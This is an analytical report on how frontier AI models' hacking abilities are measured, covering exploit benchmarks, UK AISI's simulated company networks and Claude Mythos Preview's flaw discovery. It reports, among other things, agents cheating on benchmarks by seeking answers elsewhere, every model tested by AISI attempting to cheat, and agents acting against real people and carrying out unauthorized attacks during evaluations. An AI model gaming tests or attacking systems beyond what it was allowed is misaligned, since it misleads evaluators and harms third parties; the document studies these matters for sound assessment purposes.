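Some flaws let an attacker crash a program but do nothing more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some ExploitGym tasks may therefore be impossible, and they don't have working exploits to show that every task can be solved. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) across many attempts, though a better model might still solve some of them.

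If all 198 unsolved tasks are impossible, a perfect model would score 78%, and Mythos Preview's 157 solutions would be 22% of the solvable tasks instead of 17% of all tasks. This alone wouldn't change the ranking, because every model faces the same impossible tasks. The greater problem is that a persistent model may cheat when honest work keeps failing. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on their improvised message board were among the 198 unsolved ones. The agents that looked for solutions elsewhere were mostly stuck on tasks that may have been impossible.

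Cheating can change the ranking because a model that obtains an answer gets credit for work it didn't do. Testers could detect cheating with tasks they knew were impossible, since any "solution" would be false or break the rules, but nobody knows for certain whether the 198 tasks are impossible.

OpenAI's figure also implies that each of the other 700 tasks had been solved by at least one model. All the runs in the original paper together solved only 239, but OpenAI doesn't specify how many attempts its figure reflects or whether it applied the paper's check on which flaw each exploit used.

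Models can also get answers from their training data, as may have happened in XBOW's tests on known flaws. Contest problems often come with step-by-step explanations, and *SWE-Test* (2026) cites an analysis of an older set in which a frontier model's solution-leakage rate was about 14%. *VAST* (2026) randomises surface details such as identifiers to make a memorised solution less useful, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove a model is working from scratch. Models may also look for answers during the test. According to Axios, the UK AI Security Institute reported that every model it tried had attempted to cheat on its cybersecurity tests at least some of the time.

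Memory can have a large effect on results. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, tested agents on 20 known flaws, first with the software's name and other identifying details disguised and then with them restored. The agents found the flaw in 21% of the disguised attempts and 41% of the others. Because the application was the same, about half of their success with the details restored depended on recognising the software. The agents may sometimes have used general knowledge of the software rather than a memory of the flaw, just as human testers find flaws faster in products they know well. Such knowledge doesn't help against a private service that the model has never seen.

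### A test with and without code

In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested models in white-box and black-box settings. They compared eight models, six from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and two built by their own firm.

In the white-box test, each model read 150 functions (short pieces of a program), one at a time, and decided whether each was vulnerable. Of these, 72 were harmless. The six frontier models flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless functions as vulnerable, while the firm's defensive model flagged 9.7%. Even 9.7% would be troublesome in practice, because most functions in a real program are harmless. A program with 10,000 harmless functions would produce about 970 false alarms at that rate and 1,500 at 15%. But the models couldn't run anything in this test, and an agent that tries to exploit each suspected flaw could discard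 many of its own mistakes.

The black-box test used five web applications written for the study, including a shop and a bank, with 118 known flaws in total. The agents had user accounts but no source code. Claude running in Claude Code found 17 of the flaws (14%) with only a general instruction to look for them. It found 36 (31%) with a browser and a professional testing tool.

These totals are the sum of the results for each application. The study's headline figures are lower, at 4–8% without the extra tools and 10–19% with them. The top of each range matches the combined results for only two of the five applications, so the headline figures make models without the extra tools look worse than the full results do.

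The largest improvement came from a testing methodology. Dahiya and colleagues wrote a separate agent for each kind of flaw that follows a professional's routine. To check whether one customer can read another's data, for example, the agent logs in as two users, compares the replies and reports a flaw only if one user receives the other's data. With this methodology and the same tools, Claude found 83 of the 118 flaws, or 70%. In a fourth version, a fixed program confirmed each finding, rather than the model doing so. This version found 68 flaws without the external tools and cost $3–5 per application, compared with $15–30 for the ordinary approaches.

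Part of the gain may come from the extra information the new agents had rather than from their method. They worked through a specification listing the application's functions, whereas the simplest version started from a web address. The same people wrote the routines and the applications, so they knew which kinds of flaw to cover. The methodology also didn't work equally well with every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 48 flaws with it but also made 45 false reports.

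Dahiya and colleagues conclude that cybersecurity needs specialised models, which their firm builds. Their best black-box result does not support this conclusion, because it came from Claude, a general model, with better instructions. They also generated training data for their own models from the benchmark's applications, which makes those models' black-box results hard to interpret.

Dahiya and colleagues tried to include Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8, two of the strongest models at the time, but their requests were repeatedly denied as a potential cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.5 isn't among the study's eight models either, and GPT-5.4 refused so often that it couldn't complete the workflow.

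No one appears to have published results for newer models on these five applications. In XBOW's tests, GPT-5.5 missed far fewer web flaws than GPT-5, so the 14% figure probably understates what current models can do with a simple instruction. The age of the models doesn't fully explain the low coverage, though, because the newer Opus 4.8 found under 20% of Yang and colleagues' disguised flaws without source code. Those flaws were probably harder, and it had only 20 minutes for each.

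### What a valid measure needs

A benchmark that tested OpenAI's claim directly, by measuring how well a model finds unknown flaws from outside, would have to meet five conditions:

- The flaws must be unpublished, so that the model can't have read about them.
- The agent must have no code, which rules out a binary as well as source and ideally also open-source applications that it may know from training.
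- The testers must know how many flaws the target contains, as nobody did on the university network where ARTEMIS and the professionals competed.
- False reports must cost something, because an agent that called every page vulnerable would otherwise miss nothing.
- Every agent must have the same budget of time and money. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, the ExploitBench run cost about $36,000 for Mythos Preview and $3,000 for GPT-5.5, so the difference in their scores partly reflects spending.

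The third condition is the hardest to meet without giving up realism. Lbath and colleagues point out that people can check every flaw an agent reports in real software, but the flaws it misses are unknown. *SWE-Test* notes that scoring agents against a fixed list gives a biased result because the list is never complete. Testers can plant flaws in their own application, as Dahiya and colleagues did, but planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, which the application may also contain.

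### The closest attempts

Two benchmarks from 2026 come closest to these conditions. Yang and colleagues' AnonVul contains 132 flaws in how applications enforce their own rules. One flaw let an ordinary user of a log-management program create an access token belonging to an administrator. Such flaws cause no crash or error message, because the program performs a normal operation for the wrong person.

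Each agent attacked every application twice, once from outside with a user account and once with the source code as well. This comparison is fairer than Dahiya and colleagues', which used different tasks for the white-box and black-box tests. Access to source code raised the success rate across six agents from 11% to 18%. Opus 4.8 did best in both settings, succeeding 20% of the time without the code and 27% with it.

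More time made little difference. Agents given a larger budget succeeded in only 8 of 160 attempts on difficult flaws, although 20 of the failures were GPT-6 Astra runs that were blocked.

AnonVul's main weakness is that the flaws it uses are public, so the validity of its results depends on how well the disguise keeps agents from recognizing them. It also gives credit for only one particular flaw in each application, even if an agent finds a different real one.

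*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is better at catching unknown flaws. It has 495 hidden checks for 13 Android apps. Each check tests whether a rule still holds after an attack, such as the rule that only the home-automation app may report the location of the owner's phone. A check can therefore catch a flaw that its author didn't know about. The project found 23 previously unreported flaws, and maintainers confirmed 12 of them.

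Agents broke a rule in 28.8% of cases with only the app's binary and in 32.8% with its source code. This difference is much smaller than in AnonVul, but the agents could take the binary apart, which they couldn't do with a closed service. The apps are also open source, and the agent's instructions named them, so a model may have known their code from training. Agents found more distinct flaws with the source code (17) than without it (12).

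The table compares these benchmarks with the five conditions.

| Benchmark | Unpublished flaws | No code | Full count of flaws | Cost of false reports | Budget per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | No | No; source and binary | Agent gets the flaw | Not relevant | 2 hours |
| CyberGym, main task | No | No; source and binary | Agent gets a description | Not relevant | Varies by test |
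| Dahiya and colleagues, black-box | Written for the study | Yes | 118 listed flaws | Counted in some runs | Usually 30–60 minutes |
| AnonVul, black-box | Public but disguised | Yes | One target flaw per task | None | 20 minutes and $5 |
| MobileCybench, app only | Many | No; binary | No; checks rules instead | One submission per run | 2 hours |

Neither AnonVul nor MobileCybench gives a clear result for the newest models. AnonVul has no score for GPT-6 Astra because of the blocked runs. In MobileCybench, Claude Opus 5 refused in 42% of its runs even though Zhang and colleagues had Anthropic's approval for security research, so its score reflects its safeguards as well as its skill. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face intrusion, ranked first among the five agents, with no recorded refusals. Given only the app, it broke a rule in 7 of the 13 apps when it attacked from another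 app on the victim's phone. When it attacked over the network with an ordinary user's account, which is closer to the situation at Hugging Face, it succeeded against 2 of 12 apps, the same two as every other agent.

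## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

OpenAI presented the Hugging Face intrusion as real-world confirmation of what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found on simulated networks. Most benchmarks test one part of an attack, but these networks require a model to carry out a whole attack, from a foothold inside a company to control of something valuable. By April 2026, only one model had got through AISI's first company network. By December, two models had taken over a much harder one in every run they completed, though no one was defending either network.

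### Two networks with planted flaws

AISI began with capture-the-flag problems, many adapted from public ones. It started building its own ranges because these problems were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*).

"The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the agent starts by mapping the network and exploiting a web service. It then has to steal credentials, move between machines, reverse-engineer a compiled program, tamper with the system that builds the company's software, and finally copy out protected data.

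The agent starts already inside the network. It has no credentials, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Each step is a checkpoint, and AISI reports the average number a model reaches. Because the steps mostly have to happen in order, an agent that gets stuck at step 12 can't compensate by completing later ones. The later steps also take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so going from 20 steps to 25 is a bigger achievement than going from 5 to 10.

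The other range, "Cooling Tower", has only seven steps and involves industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment.

In the main tests, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Using all of them cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Models were still making progress near the limit, so some attempts may have failed only because they ran out of tokens.

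The designers of these ranges planted the flaws and arranged them into a route. The agent has to find the route itself. In The Last Ones it does this without human help, which is about level A4 on Lbath and colleagues' proposed automation scale. But unlike an intruder in a real network, the agent can rely on a route existing. The planted flaws also aren't zero-days in products that anyone else uses. It's unclear how much code the agent can read at most of the steps, although at least one requires it to work from a binary. Success on these ranges is therefore good evidence that a model can link many steps, but weaker evidence that it can discover new flaws without source code.

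### From halfway to the end

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

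AISI then received a version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had saved later in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and the reason for the difference isn't clear.

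*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four closed models had completed The Last Ones by late July. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's US counterpart. The best two models had completed the range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, but the assessment doesn't name them. GPT-5.6 Sol may be among the four, but no separate score for it on this range appears to be public.

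AISI published little about the skill of newer models over the next few months. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people during a test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI was able to resume most evaluation work around the start of October. Before then, it published a September test of GPT-6 Astra, which examined how often the model carried out unauthorized attacks.

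The table gives the results for The Last Ones. The last two columns are calculations from the number of finished attempts.

| Model | Average steps | Finished | 95% interval for the finishing rate | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | 93.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 96.3% |
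| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 96.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Not given | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 98.4% |
| Best unnamed model by July | Not given | 7 of 10 | 35–93% | 98.9% |

### What ten attempts can show

The final column assumes that every step is equally hard and that success at one doesn't affect the next. If the chance of success at each step is *p*, the chance of finishing all 32 is *p*³². A model that finishes 3 times in 10 then has *p* = 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%. For a model that finishes 6 times in 10, *p* is about 98.4%.

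An improvement of two percentage points per step is therefore enough to double the finishing rate. It cuts the chance of failing at a step by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%. Because modest gains in reliability compound over a long attack, a model can go from rarely finishing to usually finishing without suddenly acquiring a new skill.

The steps aren't equally hard. If they were, a model that finishes 3 times in 10 should average about 18 steps, and its failed attempts should end after about 12. Mythos Preview averaged 22, so its ten attempts covered about 220 steps. The three successes account for 96 of those, which leaves about 18 for each of the seven failures. The model therefore got stuck later than equally hard steps would predict, as one would expect if the later steps were harder. Most of the failures could come from one or two difficult steps, in which case the later checkpoint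 may have improved mainly at those.

Cooling Tower is a clearer example. The same checkpoint completed all seven steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which implies about 84% success per step, compared with 98.4% on The Last Ones. A step is evidently much more work on Cooling Tower, so comparing models by step counts from different ranges would be misleading.

Ten attempts are also very few. The 95% confidence intervals for success rates of 3 in 10 and 6 in 10 overlap from 26% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would divide those successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The later version is probably better, since it also completed a range that the earlier one had failed to complete, but these figures don't show that it is twice as good.

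The average number of steps is somewhat more informative than the finishing rate because it also includes failed attempts. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. For example, Kimi K3 finished once and Opus 4.6 never did, yet their averages were only one step apart.

### Task length and doubling times

AISI also tracks progress with a larger set of separate tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a website. For each task, it records how long a human expert would need. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others.

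AISI uses a model's success rates across these tasks to estimate the length of task at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a person would need. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes, and it applies only to tasks like those in the set.

AISI estimates a doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the best models' results over time. In November 2025 its estimate was 8 months, which means growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year, for the period since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

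Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. The longest takes a person about 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

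The token limit was 2.5 million per task, a fortieth of the limit for the ranges. AISI keeps it low so that it can compare old and new models, and acknowledges that this understates what the new ones can do. The human times are also uncertain, especially for the longest tasks, where AISI has few timings. Still, AISI calculated that task lengths in METR's separate software engineering tests had doubled every 4.2 months, which is close to its own estimate.

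These figures support the claim that models have improved quickly at hacking in general. They don't isolate the skill OpenAI claimed, because the task set mixes several kinds of work and AISI doesn't give separate figures for finding flaws from outside.

### Nobody watching the network

The main objection to The Last Ones is that the network has no defenders or defensive tools, and an agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI raised this objection itself. It concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access, and said it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

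The lack of penalties matters most when an attack usually fails. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 1 attempt in 10 has about a 65% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, and about a 90% chance in 22. An attacker can keep trying on an unmonitored network, but if defenders are watching, the first noisy failure may lead them to change the passwords or disconnect the machine, preventing further attempts.

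*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measured the effect of adding AI defenders, though on other ranges. The attacking agents' success ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders and from 0% to 55% with them. In a military scenario with about 15 machines, a defender running Opus 4.6 contained the attack in 48 minutes, before the attacker took over any machines. In a company scenario, the same model tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%, but didn't stop the attack. The percentages don't transfer to real companies, because AI defenders may be better or worse than a human security team, but they do show that results from an undefended range can greatly overstate an attacker's chances.

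Some evidence also suggests that models have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, they scored 52% and 51%. Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra wasn't able to successfully attack fully hardened targets.

The lack of defenders in AISI's simulated networks limits what its results show about companies with an alert security team. But many companies don't have one, and at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed the intrusion.

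### Zero Energy

In April AISI promised ranges with active monitoring, software that protects individual machines, and people or systems that respond to attacks as they happen. Zero Energy, the simulated company that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over, partly fulfils that promise because its machines have automated protection. But no security team or AI responds to incidents at Zero Energy, or in any of the ranges that AISI has described in detail so far.

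Zero Energy took five months to build, with help from the US security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It has three separate systems for managing accounts: one for the company's ordinary work, one for administering the network and one for research. The agents started with a Linux machine on the network and no credentials for those systems. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

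Unlike The Last Ones, the network has no planted route to this goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found their own. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and combined what they learned from different systems, much as a human black-box tester does. AISI had not seen models do such original research on its earlier ranges.

This is AISI's best evidence that models can find new attack paths, but a path that nobody planned can still consist of known flaws. The systems had no updates from September 2026 onwards, so the agents may have been able to exploit some publicly known vulnerabilities. AISI also turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials, because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The published accounts describe new techniques, which is not the same as finding zero-days.

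The results are much more consistent than those from The Last Ones. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical fault cut short one other run. Succeeding in 12 out of 12 runs implies a success rate of at least 74% at 95% confidence. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429, both more than twice what GPT-6.2 Astra needed. The time of about five hours that some news reports give for GPT-6.2 Astra was its fastest run, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Engadget also reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

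The set-up mistake that helped the models was a badly configured router. AISI had meant them to break into machines on the edge of the network first, but the router let them reach protected internal services directly. Mathur quotes AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise". The mistake can't explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol still didn't get through the range. Real networks also contain accidental errors like this, but nobody yet knows how the Astra models would do on the range as AISI designed it. The next version will isolate the network better and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

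AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since they might do better with larger budgets, better harnesses or human guidance. But they might succeed less often against a real company. Zero Energy ran entirely on the company's own machines, without the cloud services most organisations use or the old systems that many keep running. Some of these differences would help someone attacking a real company, and others would hinder them.

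The NCSC's position seems about right. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he thinks the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some UK company networks on their own.

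### How far behind open-weight models are

The models that did best on these ranges are closed, so their developers can monitor their use and cut off anyone who misuses them. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it. Its developer can't withdraw it after release, and users can remove its safeguards. Defenders can therefore use the time between a closed model reaching some level of skill and an open-weight model matching it to prepare.

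In July 2026, AISI estimated this gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from separate hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. The 7-month figure comes from The Last Ones, on which GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of what it is doing in a long task.

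DeepSeek V4-Pro fits the estimate less well. It trailed by 5 months on the separate tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already 7 months old and hadn't been among the best closed models for hacking. Its gap on long attacks was therefore more than 7 months. A full attempt at the range with V4-Pro cost about $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2.

How far Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, trails the best models depends heavily on the measure. It completed The Last Ones about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so. However, UK AISI and CAISI found that it averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. Its average was closest to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months old. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript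 engine, Kimi K3 never got as far as running its own code in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting any of this work.

Haigh estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 6 months, and he expects some with skills comparable to GPT-6 Astra's to appear during 2027. Astra was released in September 2026, so with that lag they would appear between January and March 2027. This assumes that open-weight developers can repeat the largest recent advances as quickly as they repeated earlier ones. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether they would, because the open-weight models it had tested were catching up with closed models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

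## Claude Mythos Preview and the search for flaws in source code and binaries

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated company network, but it is better known for finding flaws in software whose source code it can read. In April 2026 Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected defenders. Nearly all the public evidence of its skill at finding new flaws comes from source code, with a little from compiled programs and hardly any from remote services. This evidence therefore shows what an attacker gains from having the source code.

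### How the model searched

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, started Mythos Preview in Claude Code, and asked it in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. It could also add logging or use a debugger. It ended each run by reporting either no flaw or a flaw with an exploit and the steps to reproduce it.

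The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. Many copies of the model then worked at once, starting with the highest-rated files. Each copy started from a different file so that they didn't all find the same flaw. At the end, another copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important enough to pass on.

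Most of the published flaws are memory errors, partly because these are easy to confirm. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects invalid uses of memory while a program runs, so testers can check whether a memory error reported by a model is real. Testers normally add the tool when they compile a program from its source code, so having the code helps them confirm flaws as well as find them.

Professional reviewers then checked the most serious reports by hand. As of April, they had reviewed 198 and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports lower exact agreement, "well over half", in a later, larger set, where the model tended to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers did.

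Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) raises the separate problem that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many false alarms the model produced before filtering. Other models that detect nearly every real flaw also report plausible but nonexistent ones in code that is already correct. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings the model rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be high or critical, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. These figures are good, but they exclude any findings the model's own checks had already discarded.

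### What it found with the code

The oldest flaw Carlini and colleagues describe had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let a remote attacker crash any machine that accepted ordinary internet connections. As with the theatre's ticketing flaws, the danger came from combining two mistakes. The first, a missing check, was harmless in normal use. The second was in code that normal traffic could never reach, but an attacker could reach it by exploiting the missing check.

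This flaw shows the value of source code particularly well. An outsider could have caused the crash without the source code, but would have had almost no reason to try the one unlikely input required. The model could find both mistakes in the code and work out what input would connect them.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

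The model also found a 16-year-old memory error in the video converter FFmpeg that every automated test and human reviewer had missed. Carlini and colleagues think the error would be hard to turn into a working attack.

A third flaw, in FreeBSD's file-sharing server, was much more dangerous. The model found it after several hours of scanning and wrote an exploit for remote code execution with no human help beyond the initial request. This is about A4 on Lbath and colleagues' scale, since a person picked the target and the model did the rest.

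Accounts differ on how easily an attacker could use the FreeBSD flaw. Anthropic states that anyone on the internet could take over an affected server, but Penligent's *Anthropic Mythos, Strong Claims and Thin Binary Proof* notes that, according to FreeBSD's advisory, this kind of attack requires an authenticated user. Penligent, which sells AI security tools, acknowledges that Anthropic may have found a way around that requirement, and Anthropic does describe one.

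Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them because of the kernel's layered protections. However, when it started from an ordinary user's account on the machine, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws.

The largest measured improvement over earlier models was in writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability worried Anthropic most, especially when the model combined several partial exploits into a complete attack.

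Outsiders could check few of these claims in April, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. OpenBSD had published a fix for its flaw, which confirms that the flaw was real. For many others, Anthropic published only a hash, a string calculated from a document that lets anyone check later whether the document has changed. A hash can show that Anthropic had written a report by a certain date, but not that the report was correct.

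### Working from a binary

Anthropic's post also covers closed-source programs, though much more briefly. The model starts with a stripped binary, which lacks function and variable names, and reconstructs plausible source code. The researchers then give it both the reconstruction and the binary, and ask it to look for flaws in the first and check them against the second. They run it many times, as they did with open-source projects.

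Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview also found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. It found ways to crash remote servers, flaws in smartphone firmware that gave full control of the phone, and chains of flaws that allowed privilege escalation on desktop computers. All the work took place offline, on copies of the software. Carlini and colleagues don't state how many programs the model examined or how often it failed, and none of these flaws was public when Anthropic published their post, so readers can't compare the model's success on binaries with its success on source code.

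Penligent argues that this isn't true binary-only research, because the model does its main analysis on something that resembles source code. This criticism of the method seems too strict. Human specialists also use decompilers, and the model had to produce the reconstruction from the same binary that any attacker could obtain. Penligent makes a stronger point when it calls the public evidence thin.

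Reconstructed code is also less reliable to analyze than the original. Penligent cites a 2022 study by Mantovani and coauthors in which the same vulnerabilities were still detectable in decompiled code in 71% of cases, but with substantially more false alarms. A language model might handle missing names and odd structure better than older analysis tools, or it might produce a convincing but wrong explanation of what a function does. Anthropic's instruction to check findings against the binary suggests its researchers expected some mistakes of this kind.

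According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, for roughly $2,000 each. Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows kernel's source code, so the model presumably worked from binaries for the Windows exploits. Because the flaws were already known, this is evidence that the model can exploit flaws, not that it can find them.

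### Cloudflare's fifty repositories

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for millions of websites, tested Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company first asked an ordinary coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a repository. The agent found some, but in a repository of a hundred thousand lines, one session usefully covered perhaps 0.1% of the places an attacker might target. The agent then ran short of working memory and could lose track of earlier findings.

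Cloudflare therefore built a harness that divides the work. One agent maps the repository and writes a description of it for the others. About fifty agents then search at once, each looking for one class of flaw in one part of the code. An independent agent, which has different instructions and cannot report flaws of its own, tries to disprove each finding. For flaws in shared libraries, other agents trace whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw through the programs that use the library. Cloudflare considers this tracing the most important stage.

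The searchers deliberately report too much, and Cloudflare says models asked to find bugs will report some whether or not any exist. Mythos Preview hedged less than earlier models and more often supplied a working proof, which made its reports quicker to judge. The Indian Express reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity, and that its team thought the false-alarm rate was better than human testers'. Cloudflare also saw more false alarms in C and C++ than in languages that prevent most memory errors. Carlini and colleagues had no false alarms in FFmpeg, which is written in C, but they counted only findings that AddressSanitizer had confirmed.

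### One flaw in curl

curl, a program and library for transferring data, is a useful contrast because its developers had already searched it with several AI tools. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, describes the result of a Mythos Preview scan of about 178,000 lines of its code in May. Stenberg, who leads the project, had expected a long list, but the report contained five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, his security team had rejected three as false alarms and reclassified the fourth as an ordinary bug. The fifth was real, but low in severity.

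Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing". He had reason to be unimpressed, since other AI tools had led to two to three hundred bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. But he acknowledges that those tools searched first, when there were more bugs and some were easier to find. He also hadn't run the scan himself, so nobody knows what a larger budget or a harness like Cloudflare's would have found. He thinks AI tools in general find far more flaws than older code analysers did.

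The scan missed real flaws. curl's next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low, and one of them had been in the code for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. In October the project prepared to fix 22 more. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, rates one of these as high, a severity the project has rarely assigned. He doesn't say what tools found the 22, and some may have entered the code after May. Still, a short report on a well-tested program doesn't mean the program is nearly free of flaws, even when the model has the full source code.

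### Whether other models can do it

The curl results suggest that smaller models can also find flaws in source code. AISLE, which sells an AI security system designed to work with any model, says it found six of the 18 flaws fixed in June, while researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each, according to Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (2026). The count alone doesn't prove AISLE's claim that its system can beat frontier models at a fraction of the cost, because AISLE may have searched longer, and its system also has to run on some model. It is better evidence that a good harness and sustained effort matter a great deal.

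Cloudflare made a more direct comparison by running other frontier models in the same harness. Those models found a fair number of the same bugs, but usually stopped after describing a bug. Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack and show that it worked.

Human help can also make up part of the difference between models. Carlini and colleagues report that an independent research company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview needed none.

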